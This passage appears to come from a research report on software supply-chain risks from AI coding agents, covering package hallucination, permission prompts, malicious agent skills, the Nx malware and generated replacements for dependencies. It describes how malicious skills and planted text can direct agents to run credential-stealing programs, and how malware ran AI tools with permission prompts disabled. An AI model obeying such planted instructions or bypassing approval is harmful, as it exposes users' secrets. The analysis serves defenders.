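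| Method | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeLlama | Qwen2.5-Coder | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 8.39 | 6.27 | 3.25 | 4.93 | 5.71 |
| Retrieval | 5.77 | 5.94 | 3.33 | 4.79 | 5.15 |
| Self-checking | 7.55 | 3.98 | 1.95 | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| Retrieval and self-checking | 6.17 | 1.30 | 2.54 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| PackMonitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retrieval helped only a little here, and it slightly raised the package hallucination rate for Qwen2.5-Coder. It worked better in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, where it cut the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%.

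Further training can also make a model invent fewer package names, but it can make the model much worse at coding. In a separate test of models retrained by Spracklen and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the share of programming problems it solved on HumanEval, a standard benchmark, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

PackMonitor works while the model is writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of a few characters each, and gives every possible next token a probability. PackMonitor watches for a `pip install` command in a block of code. When the model starts to write the package name, PackMonitor blocks every token that could not lead to a name on its list of 706,618 PyPI packages. If p(t) is the original probability of token t, the new probability is

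p(t) ÷ (sum of p over all allowed tokens) if t is allowed, and 0 if it is not

The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry on the list, so it cannot write an unlisted name in such a command, however high a probability it assigns to one. Preparing the list in advance keeps the delay small, and answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long as without the tool.

PackMonitor guarantees only that the package exists. If the model was about to invent a name, PackMonitor makes it choose the name of a real package, which may do something else entirely. The installation then succeeds where it would otherwise have failed, so the developer may not notice the mistake. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this produced the right package. They found no change in HumanEval scores, but that benchmark consists of short, self-contained functions and hardly tests the choice of packages.

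The list also has to be trustworthy. Liu and colleagues recommend updating it regularly so that the model can name new packages, but an update could add a malicious package that an attacker has just registered. They tested the method only on `pip install` commands in chat answers, so it might not block a false name in a manifest or in a coding agent's work. Using the method also requires control over how the model chooses each token, which customers of a hosted model often do not have.

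A company that runs its own model could replace the full PyPI list with a list of packages it has approved. An attacker would then gain nothing by registering an invented name, at least for the commands PackMonitor covers, because the model could not write that name until the company approved the package.

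## Do coding agents weaken checks or open new ways in?

A developer who types an install command has a last chance to notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* argues that this pause has limited the harm from careless installation, and that coding agents remove it by reading a project's instructions and running the commands themselves. How much this weakens security depends on how well people used the pause to check what they were installing, and on what checks agents make instead. Agents may also add new risks, because they rely on outside tools, instructions and settings files that attackers can tamper with.

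### What developers checked before AI

*Trusting code in the wild* (2024) surveyed 285 developers in the Rust community, and only 24% said they often reviewed a package before adding or updating it. About half said they often considered the contributors' reputation when reviewing. In an earlier survey it cites, developers and security experts rated code review the best protection against supply-chain attacks, but also one of the most expensive.

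Most people used quicker signs of quality. The studies summarised in *Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023) mention popularity, recent activity, documentation and the number of contributors. By contrast, *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) describes a survey in which developers generally gave no rationale for their choices and used any package that did the job. Some teams were stricter. Three of the people interviewed for *TrustSECO* (2021) described a formal procedure for selecting packages, and another said that colleagues reviewed the library's code.

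Even after seeing which security-sensitive functions their dependencies used, only 44.6% of the 110 developers in *What's in a Package?* (2024) said they would consider this information when choosing a package. That figure includes the 20% who would keep their current package and use the information only for later decisions.

People also miss wrong package names. The Python package sklearn is obsolete, and its page directs visitors to install scikit-learn instead. *Setup Complete* reports that sklearn was still downloaded about 1.8 million times in one month in mid-2026. Agents and automated builds probably account for some of those downloads, but people were making this mistake long before coding agents existed.

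Most developers, then, glanced at a package's name and reputation before installing it. They did this for the packages they chose themselves, but hardly ever for transitive dependencies.

### What agents check before installing

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents look at the evidence that projects publish about their own releases. Shan copied six research programs and gave most of the copies a digital signature, a provenance record, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels. Some of the signatures and provenance records came from the wrong identity, as they might after a takeover. Three models then had to install the software in 1,920 trials. In nine trials, the agent opened some of this evidence before it installed the program or the session ended. No agent ran a command to verify any of it.

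The overall rate of 0.5% depends heavily on one small model, run on a laptop, which supplied 1,200 of the trials and never opened any evidence. All nine trials in which an agent did open the evidence used Claude Sonnet 5, and they made up 2.5% of that model's 360 trials. Three of the most capable models did no better in a smaller test, where an agent opened the evidence in one of 194 trials.

Shan's agents had no internet access, so they could not look up a package's history. Reading the program's source code did not count as a check. Agents also rarely have anything to verify in real projects. Of 30 scientific projects Shan examined in earlier work, two had signed releases and one had a provenance record.

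*Setup Complete* tested more familiar warning signs, using nine combinations of coding tool and model on projects whose setup instructions contained a trap. The agents avoided obvious misspellings in 268 of 270 runs, but when the instructions sent them to an untrusted registry, they avoided it in only 47 of 180. The coding tool mattered as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided one untrusted registry in all ten runs with Claude Code but in only nine of 30 with GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. On a different registry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with Copilot's tool than with Claude Code.

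Neither study had people attempt the same installations. A person might well have followed the same instructions, since thousands of legitimate projects tell users to add a second registry. On this evidence, agents are good at spotting obviously wrong names but poor at questioning where a package comes from. Nobody has shown that they are worse at either task than an ordinary developer in a hurry.

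### Do permission prompts preserve the decision?

Many agents can ask for permission before they run a command, which in principle leaves the decision with a person. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees were cautious about certain requests, including those to install packages.

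People who carefully review a coding agent's code do not seem much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was higher among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%), and this gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

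These accounts are self-reported, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct data. Users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure is hard to interpret alone because most requests are harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

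The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers did poorly enough to suggest a real problem. A malicious package should be harder to notice than a clearly dangerous command, because an ordinary install command with a plausible package name looks routine.

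Permission requests often leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of harm done by agents to users' files. In 31 of them, the request gave too little information, such as the name of a setup script but not what the script would do. In another 80 or so, the user had allowed all actions in advance. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off.

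None of these figures covers package installation separately. They give good reason to doubt that permission requests are a reliable check on packages, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Review of changes to manifests

Whoever reviews the agent's pull request may take a second look at a new dependency. By then the agent has often installed the package, so the review can protect the project and its users but not the machine the agent ran on.

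Reviewers seem to be under strain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests written partly by AI received fewer comments and reviews, and were merged faster, than those written by people alone. They may also have received less review because the changes were simpler.

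*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev, focusing on security-relevant files. It found at least one security smell, a pattern that often indicates a weakness, in 38.9% of the pull requests. Supply-chain integrity problems made up 82.3% of the smells. Review missed 81.1% of the genuine passwords and keys leaked in these changes, although people had introduced about two-thirds of those leaks. This result is discouraging because a leaked password is easier to recognise than a bad package, but it is still indirect evidence about dependencies.

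Weak evidence also suggests that maintainers do not accept every dependency agents add. In Twist and Zhang's sample, maintainers merged a smaller share of agents' pull requests that added dependencies than of agents' pull requests overall, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to the packages.

No published study seems to measure how often people check a package that an agent has added to a manifest, or whether they check it less often than one added by a colleague. Claims about this are opinion, including the common one that reviewers approve such packages without checking them. The earlier comparison of agents and people therefore depends on a guess about the share of additions that go unchecked.

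### Connectors and skills

Agents also have dependencies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI tools to other programs and services. An MCP server is a connector that might, for example, let an agent query a company's database. Many MCP servers are ordinary packages that run on the developer's machine and bring in transitive dependencies, much as an editor plug-in brought in the malicious LiteLLM release. An MCP server also sends text to the model, so an attacker can use a malicious one to try to mislead the agent as well as to run code.

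Plate and Compagna analysed 10,663 GitHub repositories containing MCP servers. They found that individuals had built 75% of the servers and that 82% used sensitive functions. These figures measure little more than exposure, because individuals also maintain many ordinary packages and an MCP server can hardly work without access to files, databases or the network.

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. Developers download skills from public registries much as they download packages. According to Unit 42, nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious one can use the agent's access to files, passwords and logged-in accounts. A malicious skill doesn't need to contain a program, because a plain English sentence can tell the agent to run a command.

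In an early audit, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for users of the OpenClaw agent, and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious, according to Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026). But 335 of the 341 came from a single campaign.

Paubox reports that researchers found about 600 malicious skills in March 2026 and more than 3,000 in May. The number of skills they scanned grew faster, from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. As with packages, these figures don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill.

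### The copied skills of July 2026

The best-known case became public in August 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under an almost identical name at the start of July. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which appeared on the registry skills.sh on 5 July. The skills were harmless at first, and they began to gain installs and rise in the registry's list of popular entries. On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and keys, but the registry entries kept their reputation.

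By 2 August, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs of this family of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called these downloads in its headline, though its article explains that they were not unique users. The total also includes installs from when the skills were still harmless.

The 1.7 million installs may represent roughly 300,000 installations of the whole set of six listed skills, and fewer people than that if some installed it repeatedly. On 11 July the counters showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six, almost exactly six times as many, so people or programs had probably installed them as a set. Individual skills later reached nearly 300,000 installs each.

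The malicious instructions were in a separate document that the agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so installing a skill did not run the malware by itself. An agent that opened it could have exposed everything its user had access to, but Zenity Labs does not know how many did.

The slow detection may be more worrying than the install count. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July, and defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed online for about three weeks. The hosting companies removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so the delay was mainly in detection. These dates support Zenity's (2026) view that skills get much less scrutiny than packages, although Zenity announced the research alongside a new service for testing skills and so had a commercial reason to stress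 the problem.

### Settings files that run commands

Some of a project's settings files for editors, coding agents and package managers can hold a command that the tool runs automatically, for example when somebody opens the project or an agent starts work. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how Miasma, a worm related to Mini Shai-Hulud, altered such files in 121 repositories in 2026 so that they would start a hidden program for stealing credentials. In one project, the change had the title of a routine dependency update.

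Lockfiles do not list these files, and removing an infected package leaves them in place. Most of the tools ask once whether the user trusts the project. SafeDep, which sells security tools, writes that developers click through this question without reading it. The results on permission requests make that plausible, but SafeDep does not measure it.

AI tools are only part of this weakness. Miasma used the settings of seven tools. Three were AI tools (Claude Code, Gemini's command-line tool and Cursor), and the others were the general-purpose editor VS Code and three package managers. Coding agents have added to an existing set of trusted files. ChainDrop used similar files two months after Miasma.

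### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, malware in Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, used the AI tools it found on victims' machines. Nx has about four million downloads a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). An attacker published the malicious versions on 26 August, and they stayed online for just over five hours. Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025) calls the attack the first documented case in which malware used AI command-line tools to search for data and steal it.

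An install script started the malware, which searched for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried to use any installed Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q tool for the search, with the tool's permission requests switched off. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 1,346 public repositories linked to the attack and 2,349 distinct leaked secrets. The malware often reached developers' machines through an Nx extension for VS Code.

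The attacker got in through the install script, not the AI tools. The script already had the developer's full access, so it could have searched the same files without them. The count of leaked secrets does not separate what the AI tools found from what the script found. An attacker may still prefer to use an agent, because a request in ordinary language can cover files whose names and locations the attacker did not foresee. The activity may also look normal, since the developer uses the same tool every day.

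### Do attackers use AI to write or disguise packages?

In early August 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on research that Amazon had published a few days before. That research, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, mainly attributes four npm compromises to one group, with medium confidence. They include the takeovers of chalk and debug in 2025 and of axios, a library with more than 100 million downloads a week, in March 2026. In those three cases the group deceived a trusted maintainer. Amazon does not say that the group used AI to do so.

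The report discusses AI in a separate part about attackers in general. Amazon writes that attackers can now use AI to produce thousands of lines of tidy code with convincing documentation and invented maintainers, and that this removes signs that used to reveal malicious packages, such as poor English and copied functions. It gives no example or count of such packages and no comparison with earlier years. It also predicts that attackers will hide messages in packages to persuade AI reviewers to approve them.

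AWS reports several other changes, including malicious code split across packages, encryption that hides the code until it reaches a real target, and attackers who spend months gaining trust. None of these requires AI, and the event-stream and xz attackers were using the last two before ChatGPT existed.

Attackers almost certainly use AI to write code, as most programmers now do, but public evidence does not show whether it makes their attacks succeed more often. Researchers could test this by comparing how long malicious packages with and without signs of AI authorship go unreported, although those signs are unreliable.

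A convincing disguise also matters most for a new package that has to win users. The attacks on event-stream, xz, chalk and debug reached many people because those packages were already popular. AI might help attackers more with the earlier step of deceiving a maintainer. The xz attacker spent about two years on this, mostly making useful contributions. Coding agents can now do much of that work, so one attacker could try it on many projects at once.

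## Can generated code replace dependencies?

AI can also make dependencies unnecessary by writing the code that a project would otherwise import. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for this on X on 24 March 2026, the day attackers published the malicious LiteLLM releases. King of Computer Media's *Karpathy Issues Stern Warning* (2026) reproduces the start of the post, which lists the keys and passwords that attackers could steal through a simple install of LiteLLM. According to *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack*, Karpathy wanted developers to have a language model "yoink" basic functions into their own code instead of importing a library for them. *litellm Supply Chain Attack* includes the condition that the function must be simple enough.

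The March proposal is narrower and easier to defend than Karpathy's position in February. gu-log's *TL;DR* (2026) reports that Karpathy replaced part of torchao, a library used in training AI models, with about 150 lines of self-contained code, and quotes the remark "Libraries are over, LLMs are the new compiler."

Code inside a project changes only when someone working on the project changes it, so an attacker who takes over a package maintainer's account cannot alter it by publishing a new release. It also has no install script. AI has made such code much less work to write, which weakens the main reason for importing small packages, although AI can also make a package less work to vet.

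Private code is also a less rewarding target than a popular library. For websites, *you didnt review the framework either* makes this argument but concedes that private code has the same kinds of bugs, and that attackers' automatic tools look for common bugs without knowing what software a site runs.

Karpathy's advice would have protected only some of the people who installed LiteLLM. A program that uses one company's AI model can call that model with a short web request, which an agent can write in minutes. But many people received LiteLLM through another package. *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem* gives the example of DSPy, a framework for programs that use language models, and Callum McMahon got LiteLLM through an editor plug-in. These people would have been safe only if the packages' developers had written their own code instead of using LiteLLM.

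### Are developers dropping small packages?

Some developers say they are replacing dependencies with generated code. Paulund (2026), in *Small npm Packages Are Mostly Dead*, reports no longer installing most small npm packages, mainly because AI can write the same function in seconds. The developer of Buttondown, a newsletter service, describes in *Does that dependency spark joy?* copying about six packages into the project, rewriting about six more and replacing a charting library. The developer planned to remove axios next, which the code still called in 39 places.

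Lawson (2025), in *The fate of “small” open source*, takes the same view from a package developer's perspective. Lawson wrote blob-util, a small npm package that converts binary data between formats, and thinks the era of such packages is over. When asked to write one of its functions, Claude produced a version close to Lawson's own, longer but with slightly better error handling. But blob-util still had more than five million downloads a week in November 2025.

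Download counts are slow to reflect this change, because existing projects keep fetching a package long after developers stop choosing it. The number of new packages is a better indicator, and it doesn't suggest a decline. Socket's *ai has taken over open source* counts npm packages that get at least 100 downloads a week, groups them by the month they were created, and describes AI tools as a major force behind new packages since January 2026. Mirrors and scanners can account for many of those 100 downloads, so the count may include packages that hardly anyone uses.

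Models do not reliably choose to write their own code either. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models used third-party libraries more often than standard ones, and Vangala and Malik found that Claude Code added packages in most tasks that needed none. By contrast, *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing*, a developer's account, reports that Claude Code builds from scratch and never suggests an existing tool. The developer was making whole small applications, so both observations can be right. Twist and Zhang leave open whether agents that add few packages are reusing what a project already has or rewriting it.

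A few developers have also become warier of packages because AI may have written them. *81% of people more wary of dependencies due to AI* reports an online poll in which 40 of 49 voters said other people's use of AI had made them more wary of adding dependencies, and none said it had made them less wary. The sample was very small and self-selected.

### A function that a person can check

The npm package escape-string-regexp, one of Cox's examples of a tiny dependency, is a nearly ideal candidate for replacement. Programs often search text using patterns in which some characters have special meanings. A full stop, for example, matches any character, so a search for "1.5" also finds "125". The package puts a backslash before each special character so that it matches only itself.

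The 2019 version checks that its input is text, then uses one line of code to replace any of 14 characters. A model can write this easily, and a person can read it in a minute and test all 14 characters. Cox thought the package might never need to change again.

But later versions of the function also handle the hyphen, which has a special meaning inside square brackets. A project that had copied the 2019 version would not have received this change automatically. JavaScript gained a built-in function for the job in 2025, so new projects may need neither the package nor a generated copy.

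Most of the package's users could not have removed it by themselves. By Cox's figures, about 225,000 npm packages depended on it in 2019, but fewer than 1,000 of them depended on it directly. The other 99.5% received it through another dependency, so writing their own version would have left the original in place.

### Mistakes that a rewrite can bring back

Other tasks look simple until people start using the software. Spatie's *The robots are replacing the packages* compares two of the company's packages for Laravel, a PHP framework for building websites. Spatie is happy for agents to replace its site menu package, because a menu rarely changes once it works. It recommends keeping its business-hours package, which has to handle holidays, special closures and visitors in other time zones. An agent can write code for all of these cases, but Spatie expects it to miss any that nobody mentions.

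Governments also change their time zone rules, sometimes at short notice, so code that was correct when the model wrote it can become wrong without anyone editing it. Spatie has an interest in this argument because it sells its expertise in packages, but it also gives up part of its own catalogue.

A single missing check can defeat signature verification. In April 2022 Oracle fixed a flaw in how Java verified ECDSA signatures, a common type of digital signature. Developers had introduced the flaw when they rewrote older C++ code in Java. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, and the standard requires programs to reject it if either is zero. The rewritten code left out this check, so when both numbers were zero, the rest of the calculation compared zero with zero and Java accepted the signature for any message and any key.

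The flaw was present from Java 15, released in September 2020, to Java 18. Ordinary tests would not have found it, because the code accepted genuine signatures and rejected randomly altered ones. Human experts left out the necessary check. A model may well include it, but a team that doesn't know about the check has no reason to test for it.

PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, therefore advises anyone who rewrites mature software to read the security advisories for the original and write a test for each flaw. It expects the new version to lack protections that looked redundant in the old one. This is good advice, but the tests won't cover flaws that the original's maintainers fixed without publishing an advisory.

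### When does replacement lower the risk?

Suppose that a package has a yearly chance m of harming a project through a malicious release and a chance f of harming it through an accidental flaw. Let g be the chance that a flaw in the generated replacement does so. If each kind of harm costs the same, replacement lowers the risk when

g < m + f

For small risks, g is roughly the number of lines L, times the number of exploitable flaws per line d, times the yearly chance a that somebody exploits a given flaw. Replacement then lowers the risk as long as

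L < (m + f) ÷ (d × a)

With invented values of 0.1% for m + f, one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines and a 2% chance of exploitation, the limit is 500 lines. If the code reads files from strangers and exploitation is ten times as likely, the limit falls to 50 lines.

Small size therefore helps directly, and thorough tests help by reducing d. Stable requirements matter because each later change can introduce a new flaw, and because the developer must make changes that a package's maintainers would otherwise supply. Code that handles no passwords, keys or hostile input gives an attacker little to exploit. The escape function easily meets the first two conditions. It sometimes fails the last, since a website may apply it to whatever a visitor types, but a complete test makes up for that. Signature verification always fails the last condition.

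The assumption of equal harm probably understates the case for replacement, because a malicious package can take everything the developer's account can reach, while a bug in a formatting function may only spoil some text. But pinning and other protections reduce m, which makes dropping the package less beneficial. The package's own dependencies count towards m and f only if nothing else in the project needs them.

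### Forty-four replacements

In the largest test of the idea so far, *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) used language models to help write 44 single-file Python modules that use only the standard library. Most of the modules replace popular packages. A developer first wrote a specification, then one model session wrote the code and a separate session wrote tests. The researchers compared the results with the original library's, and a person reviewed the final version.

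Simple modules, usually under 200 lines, took one to three attempts by the model and about ten minutes. Large ones, such as a web client, took five to ten attempts or more and over an hour, and they always needed a person to design the structure.

Together with their dependencies, the 39 packages with replacements had amounted to 88 packages from 128 maintainer accounts, with 1.46 million lines of code. No ordinary project uses all 39, so replacing them would remove much less from any one project. A project that copies the replacement modules also has to trust the people who maintain the collection, at least for the version it copies.

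All 44 modules passed the tests that the researchers used during development. They did much less consistently on tests that people had written separately and that the models had not seen:

| Module | Job | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| yaml | Reads a common data format | 67 of 67 |
| dotenv | Reads settings files | 53 of 56 |
| markdown | Turns marked-up text into web pages | 80 of 110 |
| retry | Repeats an operation that failed | 7 of 36 |
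| filelock | Stops two programs changing a file at once | 0 of 13 |

Many of the failures came from differences in naming rather than faults in the code. The retry and filelock modules worked according to their own specifications but used other names or conventions. In 33 of 40 modules, the unseen tests used names that the specification did not specify. These differences would break a project that replaced a dependency with the generated version, but they matter less when developers generate a new function and write their own calls to it. The markdown result is more worrying because the two programs sometimes treated the same text differently.

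Ding and Stevens did not test the security of the generated code. They scanned the original packages and found no publicly known flaws in the versions they used, so replacing them removed no vulnerability known at the time. The benefit was in avoiding future attacks and flaws. The replacements also had no publicly known flaws, but that means little for private code.

The conditions above would also exclude several of the modules, including an encryption module, a web server and programs that parse data from outside. Comparing outputs cannot show whether encryption code leaks its key through how long it takes to run. The pure Python version of the encryption module was also 300 to 17,000 times slower than the package it replaced. A faster version uses OpenSSL, which the project then has to trust.

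No published experiment seems to compare the security of generated replacements with that of the libraries they replace. Researchers could run one with existing material. They could try the attacks that once worked on each library against several generated versions, then look for new flaws in the library and its replacements with the same tools and effort.

### Private copies and their upkeep

A generated function may contain a flaw that the original library once had or still has, because the model learned from the library's code. Vulnerability scanners can miss the flaw, as they do in copied code, because the function has no package name or version number. The blog zwischenzugs counts this as an advantage, because private code produces fewer alerts and needs no entry in the list of components that companies give their customers. Fewer false alarms save work, but alerts about real flaws are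 lost too. Tools that examine the source code can still find some flaws.

Generated code contains known types of mistake. Ding and Stevens cite a 2022 study in which about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot wrote for situations chosen because they were risky had a vulnerability. That figure is too old to describe current models, and it doesn't cover libraries that do the same jobs.

When maintainers fix a library, they publish one release, which each project has to install. Generated code has no shared release, so each project has to fix its own copy, and its owners may never learn that they need to. Copies that differ may not share the same flaw, but people who ask the same model for the same function will often get similar code.

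Even a single project can end up with several copies of the same code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five programming tasks, each series building on an established Python project. They tested four models with two agent programs each, for a total of 3,000 tasks. They counted an existing function as duplicated if the agent did not call it but wrote code that called at least 80% of the helper functions it used.

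The share of series containing a duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed hardly changed. The agents nearly always read the functions they had written earlier, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. The study did not compare the agents with humans, but it shows that a correction to a generated function may have to be made in more than one place, and that tests of whether the program works will not reveal this.

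Paulund says that generated functions need no ongoing maintenance. That may be nearly true of the escape function. For larger code, *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing* claims more cautiously that maintenance becomes more manageable when AI can explain and update the code. An agent can search a project for duplicates of flawed code and correct them all, but only once somebody knows about the flaw.

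### What happens to the shared packages?

Most projects will keep some dependencies, so their safety also depends on whether people keep maintaining them. Zöller (2026), in *The LISP curse, now coming to your ecosystem!*, fears a self-reinforcing decline in shared libraries. The title refers to an old explanation for the shortage of such libraries in Lisp, a programming language so flexible that its users found it easier to write their own. If developers generate private code instead of using shared libraries, maintainers hear from fewer users and fewer people publish libraries, which gives other developers more reason to generate code.

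*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of a related problem. In the model, people still use open-source packages, but an AI agent chooses and assembles them, so nobody reads the documentation or discovers the maintainer's paid services. AI in this model encourages people to create packages by making software cheaper to develop, but discourages them by reducing what maintainers earn from each user.

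If v is the share of use that goes through AI, the model assumes

reward per user = original reward × (1 − v)

With v at 70%, the reward falls by 70%, but development costs fall by only about 12%, enough to offset a fall in reward of about 11%. Under the paper's formulas and preferred values, the number of shared packages eventually falls by 70%. Users end up about 36% worse off, even after counting the benefit of easier use.

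These results depend heavily on how maintainers are rewarded. The 70% fall assumes that their reward comes entirely from people who deal with the project directly. Koren and colleagues calculate that package creation would not fall if at least 84% of the money came from sources that do not depend on direct contact, such as grants and company contracts. Many maintainers, like Lasse Collin of xz, were never paid, though they may value recognition. If professional developers use AI but everyone else still deals with projects directly, the model predicts more and better software.

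The model also keeps the cost of publishing and maintaining a package fixed. The number of shared packages in the model is proportional to the reward per user divided by that cost, so the number would not fall if AI cut the cost by 70% as well.

Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for designing web pages, had more users than ever, but its creator said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. The drop in visits may not explain all of the lost revenue, because the company sells ready-made page designs, which AI tools can now produce directly.

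AI has also added to some maintainers' work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that about 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless and AI-generated, and took volunteers hours to review. Reviewing such reports leaves less time for fixing real flaws. Overworked maintainers are also more likely to welcome help from a stranger, which the xz attacker exploited.

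Maintainers are using AI too. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 589,798 commits to 5,682 projects behind the most heavily used packages in 16 registries. The share that declared use of AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Many people do not declare it, so actual use was probably higher and may have risen less steeply. The figures do not measure the time AI saved, which would offset a loss of income or help.

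## Which protections work, and do they hold for coding agents?

Most projects will keep using outside code, so they need rules about what to install, when, and with what access. Coding agents usually run the same package managers as people, so a rule built into the package manager applies to both. But an agent can edit settings files and add options to a command, so it can switch off many of the rules a project sets for itself. It has much less power over rules that a registry or a company's network enforces.

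Agents already install a lot of packages. Bloom Security, which monitors agents for its customers, estimates that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that each agent installs 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day and that an average computer runs three agents. That gives 27 to 108 packages a month, which fits the estimate of 70. For developers' machines, Adebayo reports two to three installations a day, or at most about 90 a month, so the estimate of 350 makes sense only if that rate is per agent and the machine runs several. Neither article gives the number of packages people install themselves.

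### Lockfiles and pinning

A lockfile would have kept the malicious chalk, debug and LiteLLM releases out of any project that had already locked older versions. It also protects an agent's work by default, because npm reads the lockfile no matter who runs the command. But a newly added package brings in transitive dependencies that the lockfile may not list, and npm normally picks the newest versions allowed.

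An agent that runs into a version conflict can also delete the lockfile and generate a new one, as people often do. Every dependency may then move to a newer release. The strict `npm ci` command would still pass its check, because the new lockfile matches the manifest. Only a reviewer who looks at the lockfile would notice the changes, which can run to thousands of lines.

Writing exact versions in the manifest is a weaker form of pinning, because transitive dependencies can still change. In the simulations for *Pinning Is Futile*, pinning only direct dependencies even increased exposure to malicious updates in larger dependency trees, because of how npm resolves versions.

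Tools that run on GitHub's build service need to be pinned to a full commit hash, which always identifies the same set of files, rather than to a version tag. Tags can be moved to different files, which is how attackers reached projects that had apparently pinned their version of Trivy.

### Blocked install scripts

pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in version 10, released in January 2025. npm followed with version 12 on 8 July 2026. According to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, almost every worm and credential stealer that had reached npm since late 2025 ran during installation. Developers can approve the scripts of particular packages, and npm records the approvals in the manifest. GitHub (2026) explains that npm 12 also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses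 unless the project allows them.

The change closes a very common attack route. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* says that ignoring install scripts would have prevented most of the year's major attacks, including the first two Shai-Hulud outbreaks. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI, of which 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program imported them. Python's standard installer, pip, can still run a package's build code when it installs from source.

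These percentages count an obscure package the same as LiteLLM, whose malicious code ran when Python started or when a program loaded the package. They also come from attacks by people who had no reason to avoid install scripts. Attackers can easily move malicious code into a package's main file, so the share of attacks that run on import will probably rise.

Attackers have already tried one way around the block on install scripts. If a package contains a build file called binding.gyp, npm traditionally starts compiling it even when the manifest lists no install script. On 28 August 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen, an npm tool that generates code for web applications and has about 671,000 downloads a month. Most of these versions hid a command in binding.gyp, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026). SafeDep says this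 works even with install scripts disabled, but GitHub says npm 12 blocks these builds by default too. SafeDep's claim may therefore apply only to older versions of npm or to other tools.

By default, npm 12 skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and completes the installation. A stricter setting, which suits automated builds, makes the installation fail instead. With the default setting, a package that needed compiling, such as the image library sharp, fails when the program tries to load it. An agent can fix the error by approving the script with one command. npm's approval tool shows the command that a script will run but not what the command does, so the agent would have to read the code to judge whether the script is safe. No published study seems to measure how often agents approve scripts without inspecting them.

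### Cooldowns

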